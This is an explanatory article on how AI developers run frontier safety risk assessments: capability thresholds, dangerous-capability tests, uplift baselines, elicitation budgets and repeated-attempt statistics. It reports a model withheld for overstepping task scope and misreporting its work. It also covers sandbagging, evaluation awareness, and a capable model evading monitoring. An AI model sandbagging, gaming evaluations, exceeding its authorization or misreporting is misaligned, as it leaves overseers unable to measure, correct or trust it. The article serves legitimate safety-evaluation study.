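# Frontier Safety Risk Assessment at AI Developers: Dangerous-Capability Evaluations and Safety Reports

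## What a frontier safety risk assessment is

In a frontier safety risk assessment, an AI developer judges whether its strongest models could help cause catastrophic harm, and whether its protections against that harm are good enough to go ahead. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Developers do most of the assessment before release and some of it during training, and they publish an account of the result.

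In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished such an assessment for its model GPT-6.2 Astra. It published the findings in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026); a system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI determined that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI also released the model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), subscribers to several ChatGPT plans had access from the first day, with stricter default limits on help with cybersecurity.

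OpenAI could, at least in principle, give a model its highest rating, Critical, and release it at the same time. The rating is based on what the model can do without its safeguards, while the release decision takes those safeguards into account.

### What the rating means

The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, what it tests, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Each of Astra's ratings corresponds to a sentence or two in that policy:

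- Critical in cybersecurity means one of two things. Either the model can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from nothing more than a high-level goal.
- High in biology and chemistry means that the model gives meaningful help to novices, people with only a basic technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. The comparison is with the tools available in 2021.
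- High in self-improvement means that the model does as much for OpenAI's research as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

These are fairly coarse claims about ability. Infobae reported that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target in testing and that the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. These results do not refute the Critical rating, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, not all of them, but they show that the rating depends heavily on how someone interprets "many". OpenAI openly says that test scores inform its determination, which is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

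Ratings also vary in how strongly they are worded. A developer can treat a model as High as a precaution, without having shown that it is High. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described the company as "treating" three models as High in cybersecurity and biology. On August 7, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and on September 1 it placed that model at the Critical level. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the company determined outright that the model meets the threshold.

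A rating determines what the developer must do, but it doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If OpenAI releases such a model, it is therefore implicitly claiming that the standard now exists and that the safeguards meet it, which requires separate evidence.

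### Capability, propensity and risk

People confuse three ideas when they talk about dangerous models: capability, propensity and risk. Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do so. Propensity is what the model tends to do in ordinary use, including things nobody asked for. Risk is the probability and severity of harm, given the safeguards. International safety standards use the word in this sense, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

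Roughly, the expected harm from one kind of attack is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage when it does. A capability test bears mainly on the chance of success, and it usually measures that chance with the safeguards off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker succeeds 1% of the time alone and 4% of the time with the model's full help, and that safeguards block this help for nine in ten attackers. The average success rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4%, or 1.3%. If attempts and damage stay the same, the risk is 30% higher than without the model, but it would be four times as high if the safeguards failed completely. Even with working safeguards, 30% is probably an underestimate, because the attackers who get past them are likely to be the more competent ones. More people may also attempt attacks because the model can help them.

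When the model itself is the actor, its propensity replaces the number of attempts. In September 2026 CBS News reported, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that OpenAI had withheld an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on staying within the scope and authorization of its tasks and on telling users what work it had done. These are problems of propensity, and OpenAI did not cite a dangerous ability. Within two months, the company withheld this model over its behaviour and released another that it rated Critical for its abilities. These decisions are hard to explain if capability ratings are read as risk ratings.

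Why build thresholds on capability at all, if risk is what matters? Mostly because a developer can test capability before anyone gets hurt. Nobody has good statistics on how many people would attempt a biological attack with an AI model's help, and waiting for incidents to supply them is not an option. The cost is that a capability threshold is blind to everything else in the formula. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in a passage that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces, takes a middle course: signatories must define their risk tiers by capabilities, and may add propensities and risk estimates. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do and follows the developers' policies.)

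### The chain of work

The assessment starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an actor, or the AI model itself, could cause a particular harm. In the threat model behind OpenAI's High rating for biology, the actor is a novice and the harm is a terror attack with a known biological agent. OpenAI divides the path to that harm into five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. Most novices would get stuck at one of these stages, and the assessor wants to know whether the AI model would get them past it.

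The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind gives the clearest account of this step among the policies that METR collected. It identifies the main paths to severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them.

The developer then runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model has an ability that the threat model depends on. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers and sets an indicative threshold for each test, a score that it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a session in which outside experts try to get dangerous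 help from the model. Some studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

Testers may evaluate a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, instead of the finished product. They often want a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow requests without refusing, because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. Without one, they can report a refusal-adjusted score, which accounts for the questions the model declined. All of this is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, training and computing budget. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, since users may later get more out of the same model.

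A model can make a test unreliable by recognizing that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He worries that sandbagging may have affected the biology scores, though he presents this only as a suspicion. Because of this possibility, a low score alone is no longer strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

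If the model reaches a threshold, the developer assesses the safeguards, which are the measures that reduce risk from a capable model. They include refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, access limits, and security for the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's protections. Under OpenAI's framework, the developer can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called residual risk. An internal group at OpenAI then recommends release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or calls for stronger ones, and company leaders decide.

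The developer then publishes its findings. A system card covers one release, while in a periodic risk report the developer argues how much risk all its models pose together, given its safeguards. Monitoring continues after release because the developer's judgement of the risk can go out of date. People find new ways to get around the model's refusals, and the developer changes what the model can access. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are not working as expected, and to reassessing a model after a significant change, such as letting customers train it further.

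In practice, the order is looser. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before formally determining that it has. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, so the first real decision comes well before launch.

Older safety-critical industries follow a similar sequence, which Ziosi and colleagues divide into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation of risk. In AI, an "evaluation" is a test and belongs to the analysis stage, whereas "risk evaluation" in the older standards means deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under those standards, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it has any results. OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in advance, but it judges residual risk by whether safeguards "sufficiently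 minimize" it, and its framework attaches no probability to that phrase. Google DeepMind (2025) has moved some way toward the older practice by explicitly determining whether risks are acceptable. A reader of any framework should first check how it defines acceptable risk, because a developer can test meticulously and still leave this undefined.

### The usual risk areas

Most frameworks cover a similar list of dangers. The counts below come from METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, and a few entries are vague enough that they could be counted either way.

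- Biological and chemical weapons appear in eleven of the twelve. Some developers group them with nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI does not track nuclear capabilities as closely, partly because nobody can fully study them outside classified settings.
- Cyberattack appears in ten, or eleven if Cohere's entry on malware counts.
- Automated AI research appears in six. The harm is indirect: a model that greatly speeds up AI development could bring on the other dangers faster than people can detect and control them.
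- Loss of control appears in about four, under names such as misalignment or autonomous replication. It covers cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it.
- Manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, appears in two, those of Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

Manipulation gets so little coverage partly because of how developers define severity. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The company argued that its framework is for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion does not fit. It handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. That position is consistent,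 but it depends heavily on the definition. A manipulated election may kill nobody and has no obvious price, so a measure in deaths and dollars will tend to miss it even if the harm is serious.

The areas also overlap. OpenAI notes that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy could get past the monitoring and isolation the company relies on to manage every other risk. The company therefore studies long-range autonomy, sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards as research categories, and it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked area.

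### From voluntary policy to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress before the next summit, in Paris.

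By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. They differ a good deal in substance, so the existence of a framework is weak evidence about how a company assesses risk. All twelve describe protections for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to eliciting a model's full capabilities.

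Legal requirements followed in 2025 and 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out corresponding commitments under the EU AI Act. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, to show how its practices meet these requirements. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone checking the company's compliance has to establish which definition applies.

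Models have since reached capability levels that developers treated as future possibilities in their first frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before it had one. The company was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced its first Critical model.

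## Setting thresholds and choosing the tests

A developer tests whether its model has an ability that a biological attacker would need, because it cannot test directly whether the model would lead to an attack. Working out which ability to test takes several steps, and each involves a judgement that may be wrong.

### From a feared harm to a test

The developer first picks which harms to track. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk meets five criteria: there is a plausible path from the model to the harm, evaluators can measure the capability, the harm is severe, it is new, and it is either immediate or impossible to remedy. "New" means that the same actor could not have caused the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Measurability is an odd criterion, since a harm is just as dangerous when nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI puts some hard-to-measure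 capabilities into separate research categories, where it studies them further but does not set High or Critical levels for them.

OpenAI's threat model for biology, in which a novice carries out a terror attack, shows the remaining steps. The choice of a novice matters a lot because a trained virologist already has most of what a novice lacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the actor's position to a ladder with some rungs, such as expertise, money, materials and access, already in place. An AI model adds a few rungs, and the harm becomes feasible only if the actor can then reach the top, so the same model can be decisive for one actor and nearly useless to another.

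The five stages of the attack are, roughly, choosing an agent, getting hold of it, growing enough of it, turning it into a usable form and spreading it. OpenAI hypothesizes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that one of the main bottlenecks, the points where most novices would get stuck, is learning to work in a wet lab, where people handle liquids and living material. The company especially means learning tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, and troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed.

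A model would remove this bottleneck if it could give a novice the advice that an experienced colleague would give. That is expensive to measure, so OpenAI uses proxy tests scored by the percentage of correct answers. In one of its four tests for the High level, experts write laboratory protocols containing real-world errors, and the model has to find and fix them. Another has multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that went wrong, some with an image attached.

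Each of these steps can fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, warns in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, so that a model fails the test but still helps an attacker in a way nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses. The proxy may also not track the ability it is meant to measure. In studies that CSIS cites, a model made non-experts much better at writing a feasible protocol, but models of mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage laboratory task.

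The chain is shorter for cyberattacks because the whole operation happens on computers, and testers can run much of it in a simulated network. A cyber test therefore usually measures something closer to the feared harm than a biology test does.

### How three developers word their thresholds

The developer also derives its capability threshold from the threat model. Three large developers have set thresholds for roughly the same danger, that a person without special expertise makes a known kind of weapon. OpenAI calls its threshold High. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its threshold in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for Google DeepMind's models, sets a "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

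| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with | Harm named in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create a known threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None beyond the threat itself |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | No stated baseline | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
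| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's wording is fairly precise about the actor and the comparison but vague about how much help counts as meaningful. It doesn't settle, for example, whether the help is meaningful if two novices in a hundred succeed with the model and one in a hundred succeeds without it. The problem is worse because OpenAI uses the same sentence for tier 2 of the CBRN scale in its Frontier Governance Framework. Under that framework, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is severe, which is a far lower bar than in the Preparedness Framework, so the same description of capability can hardly be the right trigger for both.

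OpenAI's examples for the tiers help only a little. A tier 1 model "troubleshoots common failure modes", and a tier 2 model "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". These differ in degree, and a troubleshooting test has to separate them.

Google's wording comes closest to describing risk, because expected harm is probability times severity. It is also the hardest to apply, because assessors can't tell whether expected harm has risen without estimating how many people would try to cause harm and how often they would fail anyway. Testing a model cannot produce these estimates. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

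Anthropic's threshold for known weapons leaves about as much open as OpenAI's, but its threshold for novel weapons is much more specific. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred world leaders in the field. The weapon must also be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's corresponding level, Critical, covers a model that lets "an expert" develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or one that can complete the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. A model that could replace the missing specialist on a strong team, but could not enable a lone expert to complete the whole project, might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's.

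Developers also differ on whether a dangerous capability must be shown before a model crosses a threshold, or whether doubt is enough. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for dangers that appear below its critical levels. A model reaches the one for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic similarly sets its threshold for misaligned systems at the point where serious sabotage is "plausible". OpenAI's tier 2 for loss of control applies when a model "demonstrates" that it can reliably evade detection, which, read literally, requires someone to show this first. However, OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and in practice it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

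None of the three specifies a probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that American aviation rules, by contrast, allow failures that prevent continued safe flight no more than once in a billion flight hours. Under the AI thresholds, two competent teams could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model has crossed a threshold.

### Uplift over what, and for whom

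Uplift is the difference from a baseline, so its size depends on which baseline a developer uses. OpenAI's and Google's baselines are close, since few people used generative AI in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with the best AI models of 2023. This baseline is somewhat higher, so uplift measured from it is smaller.

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers also compare models with human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves with the technology can hide a steady rise in risk. For example, suppose 5% of novices complete a difficult stage with the tools of 2021, and four successive models raise this to 8%, 11%, 14% and 17%. An assessor might call each increase of three percentage points modest, even though the success rate with the last model is more than triple the 2021 rate.

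A fixed baseline avoids this but has two drawbacks. It doesn't show how much one more release adds when similar models are already available, which a developer will want to know when deciding whether to release a model. It also gets harder to reproduce each year, because the comparison group in a study with human participants has to work without AI, while search engines and laboratory software increasingly have AI built in. Still, a fixed date seems the better choice for a threshold.

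Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend as much on whom the threshold covers as on the date. Google's threshold refers to actors with low to medium resources, who may include trained people with some money, so a model could cross it by helping them while doing little for the novices in OpenAI's threshold. Average uplift can also mislead. If a model does nothing for most novices but greatly helps the most able tenth, the average will be small, even though the most able tenth are the people to worry about.

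CSIS recommends that evaluators state the harmful outcome, who would cause it, what that actor already has, and which bottleneck the model eases. They should also state the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether defenders gain from the same ability. This is a good checklist for readers of a system card, because a test score alone doesn't provide any of this information.

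### Where to put the cut-off

A proxy test needs an indicative threshold, which OpenAI sets in advance. Google adds a margin to its "alert thresholds" so that they give warning before the model reaches a critical level and before the next full assessment. There are four common ways to set a threshold.

Developers can set a threshold by giving the test to experts and taking a percentile of their scores. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile in two of its biology tests. The method is transparent, and the Frontier Model Forum reasons that if a novice with a model still performs well below expert level, the bottleneck is probably still there. But the 80th percentile is a high bar for that purpose. On the virology test, the average expert scored 22% and the cut-off is 31%, so a model could beat the average virologist and still fall below the cut-off. The samples are also small. OpenAI had 19 scientists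 take one of the tests, so the 80th percentile is roughly the fourth-best score.

To set an expert-consensus threshold, the developer takes the most common expert answer to each question and scores those answers as if one person had given them. OpenAI does this for its test of tacit knowledge. Individual mistakes tend to cancel out, so the consensus usually scores higher than a typical expert, except on questions where most experts share the same misconception.

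In an expert survey, the developer asks specialists what score would worry them instead of having them take the test, and may then add a safety margin. This is useful when no human could sensibly take the test. For example, for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI has models predict how single changes to a protein affect its function, which few people could do unaided. But the experts' answers may vary widely, because a virologist has no more experience than anyone else in judging how much danger a benchmark score implies.

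The remaining method, an empirical baseline, ties the cut-off to observed results. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using data from threat simulations, in which people work through a harmless stand-in for the attack with and without a model. For example, if models that score above 60% on the proxy test help people finish the simulation and models below 60% do not, 60% is a well-founded cut-off. For a prediction task, the developer could use the score of the best existing specialised software, since a model that does no better adds little. An empirical baseline is the best of the four methods when the data exist, but they rarely do, because a simulation with enough participants is slow and expensive.

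For ruling a capability out, a lower cut-off is the cautious choice. It produces more false alarms, but fewer dangerous models slip below it.

### Why a low score counts for more than a high one

OpenAI notes in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help rule out a capability, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached the threshold. This is because each test measures only one of the many things an attacker would need. For example, a model that cannot troubleshoot a protocol on paper probably cannot guide a novice through the laboratory work, but one that can may still be no help when a real culture dies for a reason not covered in textbooks.

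Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. Say that assessors put the probability that a new model has the dangerous capability at 20% before testing. Of the models that have the capability, 95% exceed the cut-off, and so do 40% of those that lack it. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability and 190 of them exceed the cut-off. Of the other 800, 320 exceed it as well. So 510 models exceed the cut-off and 190 of them have the capability, which is 37%. Of the 490 that stay below, only 10 have it, which is 2%. As formulas:

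- P(capable, given a score above) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 37%
- P(capable, given a score below) = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 2%

A high score less than doubles the assessors' probability that the model is capable, while a low score cuts it by a factor of ten, to 2%. The 2% assumes that nearly all capable models exceed the cut-off, which is true only if the testers bring out what the model can do. With poor prompts or too little computing budget, perhaps only half the capable models would exceed it, along with 20% of the others.

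| | Capable models above the cut-off | Other models above the cut-off | Probability of capability after a high score | Probability after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| Weak elicitation | 50% | 20% | 38% | 14% |
| Capable models hide the ability | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Weak elicitation hardly changes the meaning of a high score, but it makes a low score almost seven times less reassuring. If capable models deliberately score like incapable ones, the assessors learn nothing from the test and their estimate stays at 20%. A developer that reports low scores without describing its elicitation has therefore given very little evidence of safety. Refusals alone can make a score misleading. On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the 80% cut-off, but 90% once OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Choosing the wrong bottleneck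 to test has the same effect as weak elicitation, and better prompting does not fix it.

Adding more tests helps less than one might expect because tests are rarely independent. With the numbers from the first row, low scores on two independent tests would bring the probability down to about 0.2%. In practice, the same poor prompts or deliberate underperformance will lower both scores, and a mistake in choosing a bottleneck affects every test of it.

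GPT-6 Astra exceeded the cut-off on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level and stayed below it on the fourth. All four tests are proxies for much the same laboratory skill, so it's more natural to read the low score as one measurement that differs from the other three. One low score would be enough to rule the capability out if each test measured a separate ability that an attacker needs. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

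Faced with a figure like 37%, a developer can act as if the model had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI has done. In August, before it had rated Astra Critical, the company paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In the invented example, this policy would lead to needless safeguards for 320 of the 510 models above the cut-off. That seems acceptable if missing a capability is far worse than applying needless safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument for testing too many models in depth rather than too few. But needless safeguards are still a burden on some people, including researchers with legitimate questions.

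### When every new model exceeds the test

Tests become less informative as models improve in general, because more of the models that lack the dangerous capability also score above the cut-off. Once 95% of them do, along with 99% of the capable ones, a high score raises the probability that a model has the capability only from 20% to 21%. Low scores, which carried nearly all the information, become rare. This is called saturation, and a developer can respond to it in a few ways.

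The simplest option is to assume that every new model has the capability and keep the safeguards on. OpenAI does roughly this for the High level in biology. It says that two of its four tests may be saturated, and it is considering retiring them. This approach is safe within limits, and it takes fairly little extra work once the safeguards exist. But the rating then doesn't show how far past the threshold a model is, and safeguards that suited the first High model may not suit later ones.

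A developer can also write harder tests. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI is retiring two of its three older tests and adding three new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored below the Critical cut-offs on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI reported results on the retired tests one last time, which lets readers connect the old series with the new. A new test's cut-off has no track record, so readers have reason to check whether the developer set the cut-off before seeing the new model's score and also ran the test on earlier models.

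Changing the threshold requires more care. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google concludes on closer analysis that it is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, the company may update the threshold. This is reasonable in principle, because a high score doesn't establish that the model has the capability. But a developer would also raise the threshold if it simply wanted to release a model that had reached it. The closer analysis is what distinguishes the two cases, so a developer that raises a threshold should publish enough of that analysis for outsiders to see why the old one was too low.

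The developer can instead skip the quick tests and measure the uplift more directly. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough sequence in which developers first compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe, then test for bottlenecks, and run a threat simulation if no bottleneck remains. A simulation doesn't depend on having chosen the right bottleneck, and it can provide evidence that the capability is present or that it is absent. But it takes much longer than an automated test, which is awkward for a company that releases several models a year.

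Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed tests. It says it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and its recommendations for the industry call for a strong argument for safety instead. Such a policy does not depend on a single test that could saturate. But Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment, and without a number fixed in advance, outsiders have to judge the argument.

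## Running an evaluation, from model version to score

Once a developer has chosen a test and a cut-off, the way testers run the test can still determine whether a model scores above or below the cut-off. The testers pick a version of the model, give it tools and a computing budget, decide how many tries it gets, grade the results and check the logs for mistakes.

Developers should decide in advance which results will count. In its GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI lists the tests it used to assess each threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers, but the list would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published it before testing, because a developer that sorts its tests after seeing the scores can move an awkward result into the informational group.

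### When to test, and on which version

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may not be informative on a version that has not yet been fine-tuned. Such a model may have the relevant knowledge and still fail, for example because it ignores the answer format. A low early score is therefore very little evidence that the model lacks a capability, though a high one is worth taking seriously.

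Early testing is still worthwhile because it leaves more time for slower work, such as studies with human participants and red-teaming by experts (deliberate attempts to get harmful results out of the model). A sensible developer runs the automated tests on several checkpoints and starts the slower work once scores approach the cut-off, using a version as close to the final one as the schedule allows.

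Outside testers depend on the developer to tell them which version of a model they have. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had access to several checkpoints of an OpenAI model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for one that "was stated to be" the representative launch candidate. This careful wording is appropriate because SecureBio could not know what OpenAI would eventually release.

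The testers also choose between the safety-trained model and a helpful-only one, depending on what they want to know. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on its own. The safety-trained model refused, so the evidence about its ability came from the helpful-only version, which performed well below the level needed to do this.

SecureBio points out that a model keeps the refusals it learned in training even when the classifiers around it are switched off. To get a helpful-only version, the developer has to train one specially, which takes time and can slightly change the model's abilities. OpenAI ran both versions of GPT-6 Astra on its new biology tests for the Critical level. The helpful-only version did better at predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells (0.45 against 0.42) but worse at predicting how mutations affect a human protein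 (0.35 against 0.40). OpenAI reported the higher result on the protein test, which is the right choice when trying to rule an ability out because the higher result is closer to what the model can do.

Developers often sell one model in several forms, and they don't need to repeat every test on each. For example, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which lacks them and is limited to a few trusted partners. A capability test of Mythos 5 also shows what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed, but Anthropic has to test the safeguards themselves on Fable 5.

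Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power, and that OpenAI tests it separately only where it thinks this matters. He finds this acceptable in most cases. But for dangerous capabilities, it seems better to test GPT-5.5-Pro by default, because extra computing power is one of the main things that raise scores.

### Prompts, tools and computing budget

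A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. In one cybersecurity test, Astra had to break into a widely used browser. OpenAI used Codex, its scaffold for programming work, and gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, further instances of the model that work on parts of the task. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not give Astra any ideas.

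Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours. A tester with the same model and tools who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

Time mattered just as much in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median was about 15 hours and $168. With an eight-hour limit, AISI would have recorded at least half of the attempts as failures.

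The budget should therefore at least match what a plausible attacker would spend. Almost any criminal can afford $168, and a state can afford thousands of times as much. Testers still have to economize. ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, has 869 challenges. Running each one ten times at $168 per run would cost about $1.5 million, which a frontier developer can afford but many outside testers can't.

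Reporting the success rate at many budgets is more useful than reporting it at one. For ExploitGym, OpenAI plots successes against the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that Astra produced. If the curve is still climbing where the budget ends, the final score depends largely on the budget. If the curve has been flat for a long stretch, a somewhat larger budget would probably not raise the score, though a better scaffold might.

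Readers can't make this judgement if the developer misstates the budget. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publishing it, changing "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". No score changed, but anyone who had discounted the result because of the limit had to reconsider.

A model tested without web access may score too low, because a real attacker would have it, but a model with web access may find the answers to the test. The current version of ExploitGym keeps the model offline and blocks it from installing software during a run, partly to prevent shortcuts and partly to make it harder to escape the test environment. If the test data are unpublished, evaluators can allow web access with little risk that the model will find the answers.

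The best choice of prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To compare two models, testers should give both the same prompts. To rule out an ability, they should look for the prompts that work best for that model, even if its score can then no longer be compared with another model's. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests testing the same knowledge with several phrasings, so that the score doesn't depend on one wording.

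### How many attempts

A model that usually fails may still succeed if it can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 4 | In 10 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 63% |
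| 5% | 19% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 89% | nearly 100% |

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries, so pass@1 is its average success rate. Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's models on ten long attack scenarios, and OpenAI reports both figures. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was about 27%. Astra solved nine, with an average of 59%.

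The choice between pass@1 and pass@k depends on whether an attacker can recognize a success. A hacker can test attack programs on a private copy of the target, so pass@k with a large k is realistic. A novice with ten laboratory protocols from a model can't tell which one is right without trying them, which takes materials and weeks of work, so pass@1 is usually more realistic for biology. It is also more realistic for some cyberattacks, because failed attempts on a live network may alert its defenders.

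The formula can mislead when applied to an average over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the rest. Its average is 50%, so the formula predicts that it will solve 94% of the tasks within four tries, but it will still solve only half. Testers need to run the repeated attempts and count how many tasks the model solves.

Repetition matters even more when the model fails. A model that fails ten times out of ten may still be able to do the task. If its true success rate is p, it fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures rule out only success rates above that. A model with a true rate of 7% would fail all ten tries about half the time, and an attacker who gave it 50 tries would almost certainly succeed at least once.

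| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

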